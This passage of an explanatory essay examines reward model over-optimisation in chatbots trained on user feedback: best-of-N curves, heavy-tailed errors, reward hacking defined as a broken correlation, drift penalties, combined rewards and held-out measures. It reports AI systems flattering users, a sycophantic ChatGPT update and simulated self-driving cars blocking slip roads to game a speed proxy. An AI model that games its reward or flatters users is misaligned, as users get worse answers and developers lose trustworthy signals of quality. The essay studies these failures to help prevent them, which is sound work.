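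The gold-model experiment leaves out the possibility that the labels themselves mismeasure quality, which matters greatly for user feedback. The gold model's labels were correct by definition, so the only error was in the proxy's predictions of them. A developer who trains on hearts also faces a gap between hearts and quality. On Meta AI, the prediction error was small, since predicted and actual hearts rose by similar amounts, but helpfulness scores still fell.

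### What later work confirmed and revised

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that accuracy also rose and then fell as N increased in best-of-N selection on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Measuring accuracy required no gold model, because each answer is either right or wrong.

Methods without a separate reward model, such as Direct Preference Optimization, which Chai and Meta used, have the same weakness. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods when quality was measured by GPT-4's judgements. Correcting for reply length did not stop the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

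Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted divergence, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

Their argument uses the same slowly growing maximum as the first worked example. M comparisons involve at most 2M replies, and the data contain no information about any others. Even a perfect method could therefore do no better than pick the best of those 2M replies. The expected maximum of 2M normal draws grows as √log M.

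More data therefore helps slowly. When the number of comparisons M grows 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, √log M grows by only 40%. The permitted divergence should grow no faster than log M. In best-of-N selection, the divergence is close to log N − 1 when N is large, so doubling the comparisons would justify about twice as many candidates.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of up to 4 billion parameters and values of N up to 8,192. The rule fitted well, but for the smallest proxy, log M without the square root fitted about equally well (0.990 of the variation explained, against 0.992). They increased M by adding messages, from 2 to 1,000, with 300 comparisons for each, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of more comparisons from that of more varied messages.

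The pattern held, with a slightly looser fit, when random noise changed 33.6% of the labels. These changes didn't favour any particular kind of reply, so the result gives no reason to worry less about bias.

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) compare best-of-N selection to an auction in which the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. Under their theorem, quality can follow one of four patterns as N grows: rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

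The theorem is stated for any bounded measure of quality, but it also needs average quality to change direction at most once as the score rises. Suppose replies are bad in the lower half of scores, good up to the 95th percentile, bad up to the 99.9th and good above that. The chance that the highest-scoring of N replies is good is then 45% at N = 1, 76% at N = 4, 10% at N = 100 and 63% at N = 1,000. Measurements around one peak are therefore a poor guide to quality at much larger N.

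### Rare but enormous errors

A drift penalty is based on the assumption that a system has to move far from the original model to exploit errors in the score. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that this assumption is false if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error larger than t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t.

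Suppose the chance that an error exceeds t is 1/t³. Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a billion replies. If training makes them occur once in a thousand, the average score rises by about 1.5 and the divergence is only 0.013. If training instead makes errors above a million occur once in a million replies, the average score rises by the same amount, but the divergence is only 0.00003. Training can therefore raise the average score by any amount with almost no penalty, while nearly all replies stay the same and quality does not improve.

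If errors are normally distributed, a score of 1,000 is so improbable that producing it once in a thousand replies would require a divergence of about 500. Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed like these and independent of quality, and quality has no upper bound, weakening the penalty on divergence lets quality rise without limit.

In one study, scores from two open reward models looked mostly light-tailed. Many rankers trained on user feedback can't produce heavy-tailed scores, because they output a probability between 0 and 1. But conversation length follows a power law in Chai's data, so a reward equal to the number of messages could have heavy-tailed error, which is the dangerous kind. Chai avoids this by using a yes-or-no label for whether the conversation continued.

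Even a bounded score does not protect against the flaw in the second worked example, where the errors depend on quality. Kwa and colleagues think this kind of dependence explains the decline that Gao and colleagues found, although they do not rule out that OpenAI's reward models had heavier tails.

In the paper's example of dependence between quality and error, the score is unbiased at every level of quality. Quality is normally distributed, and the score is exact except for replies within one standard deviation of the average, where it has large random errors. Very high scores then come almost entirely from mediocre replies with lucky errors. As the developer raises the score required for selection, the average quality of the selected replies levels off. The paper gives the limit as 0, but its assumptions imply 1. A drift penalty does not make the score better at distinguishing excellent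 replies from mediocre ones with lucky errors.

### Reward hacking as a broken correlation

*Correlated Proxies* requires a proxy to correlate with the true goal only on the original model's behaviour. Under its definition, reward hacking occurs when a system optimised for the proxy does worse on the true goal than the original model did.

In one test case, a traffic simulation, self-driving cars were trained to raise average speed, which is a reasonable proxy for short journey times when people drive normally. The self-driving cars blocked the slip roads, so traffic on the motorway moved freely while other cars waited indefinitely.

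Under this definition, the second worked example counts as reward hacking only from around N = 45, where quality drops below its starting level. Khalaf and colleagues apply the term as soon as quality starts to fall from its peak. A developer who only checks that the new system beats the old one would accept N = 16, although N = 9 gives better replies.

*Correlated Proxies* also proves a minimum gain. If score and quality are in standard deviations,

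gain in quality ≥ (gain in score − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r.

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence, another measure of distance from the original model. For best-of-N selection it equals (N − 1)²/(2N − 1). With normally distributed scores and r = 0.5, the formula guarantees some improvement only up to N = 5. With r = 0.9, the guarantee lasts until N is between 50 and 60. With r = 0.11, the correlation between ratings and length in Alana's data, there is no guarantee even at N = 2. Quality may well keep improving beyond these points, but the correlation alone does not guarantee it.

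The formula suggests penalising chi-squared divergence instead of KL divergence. When training makes a reply 1,000 times as likely, the reply's contribution to the KL penalty grows with the logarithm of 1,000, about 7, while its contribution to the chi-squared penalty grows with 1,000. The chi-squared penalty should therefore do more to prevent bizarre replies. One language model experiment used a larger reward model's score as the true goal. The original model scored 16.37, and training without a penalty lowered this to 9.16. The best KL penalty gave 16.81 and the best chi-squared penalty gave 16.94, but this difference was smaller than the variation between runs with the KL penalty.

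Penalties on single replies can also miss changes that build up over a conversation. Suppose each chatbot reply has a 10% chance of ending the conversation, and training reduces this to 5%. The KL divergence is only 0.017 per reply, but the average conversation doubles from 10 replies to 20. *Correlated Proxies* therefore recommends penalising changes in the situations a system reaches as well as in its individual actions. In its simulation of insulin dosing, small changes in each dose led to dangerous glucose levels.

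### Limits on optimisation

A developer can keep the system near the replies on which the signal was informative by generating fewer candidates, stopping training early or penalising drift from the starting model. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty worked much like stopping early. It did not raise the gold score reached at a given distance from the starting model, though they caution that this may depend on their settings.

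It is hard to know when to stop optimising. Khalaf and colleagues offer an algorithm that finds the best N (the number of replies to choose from), or how far to soften the selection so that it sometimes picks a lower-scoring reply. The algorithm requires a sample of replies with true quality scores, which clicks don't provide.

The limit also has to cover the whole process because repeated rounds add up, as in the first section's flattery example. In the second worked example, three rounds of training on best-of-four picks produce as many flawed replies as best-of-64 selection.

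Limits work least well against bias, because a biased signal may favour ordinary replies. On Meta AI, the entire increase in replies containing "bye" amounts to a KL divergence of about 0.017, less than 3% of the divergence produced by best-of-four selection. A penalty strict enough to prevent that increase would also prevent most useful changes.

Sometimes even a little optimisation lowers quality. Users who are mistaken may prefer less accurate replies, as the sycophantic ChatGPT update suggests. Choosing the more popular of even two replies would then make the answer worse on average. A positive correlation between approval and quality across all conversations can hide this effect.

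### Several rewards and hard constraints

Combining reward models helps when their errors differ. If two scores each have a correlation of 0.5 with quality and independent errors of equal size, their average has a correlation of 0.63. A developer can also use the lower of the two scores, so that a flawed reply gets a high score only if both models overrate it.

Reward models trained on the same users' clicks will tend to share those users' biases, and then neither method helps. Combining different signals may offer more protection. BlenderBot's ranker for eliciting another message from the user favoured controversial replies, while its ranker for eliciting joy avoided them. But hearts, thumbs-up ratings and return visits can all reward flattery, so a developer who combines them may only become more confident in the same mistake.

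Popularity cannot make up for failing a hard constraint, such as the minimum helpfulness score that Han and colleagues proposed. In the second worked example, a filter that catches 90% of flawed replies leaves about 0.1% of candidates flawed, and expected quality at N = 64 rises from −0.33 to 0.98. But with more optimisation, at N = 640, a flawed reply again wins 47% of the time.

A constraint must also measure the right thing. *Correlated Proxies* objects that constraints only move the problem, since someone still has to specify them. A filter built from user reports will miss the errors that users like, while one from an independent source can correct only biases that somebody has thought to look for.

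### Fresh labels and held-out measures

Developers can also retrain the reward model on fresh labels for the current model's replies, as Meta did for its character chatbots. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing the same total distance d into k rounds adds βd log k to the gold score. By that formula, going from one round to two raises the score as much as going from two to four.

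In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF on small language models, with a gold model in place of people. Over-optimisation decreased over the rounds, but for most methods the gains diminished after the third, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. Training each reward model on the comparisons from every round so far worked much better than the alternatives. Restarting each round from the original language model was the most robust choice, because models that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early over-optimisation.

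Fresh labels correct a reward model's errors in predicting what users will click, but they can't correct the clicks themselves. If the new language model flatters users and they like it, the next dataset will contain more flattery marked with a thumbs up. The reward model trained on that dataset will predict approval more accurately but still reward flattery. Wolf and colleagues' experiment could not show this, because any reply their gold model scored highly counted as good.

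The remaining remedy is to track a measure that the developer never optimises, such as expert checks of answers or users' later wellbeing. Because training does not optimise this measure directly, it can show when the score no longer tracks the intended quality. It has to measure something different from the training signal, since a measure that differs only in name can share the signal's flaws. Users' daily returns to ChatGPT, for example, were higher for the sycophantic version, as were thumbs ratings.

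A held-out measure loses its independence if developers use it to choose among many versions. If they pick the best of 20, the winner is expected to score 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. If the measure's correlation with quality is 0.5, only half of that lead reflects higher quality. Developers can keep a second measure for one final check after choosing a version, but the check is useful only if a bad result can stop the release.
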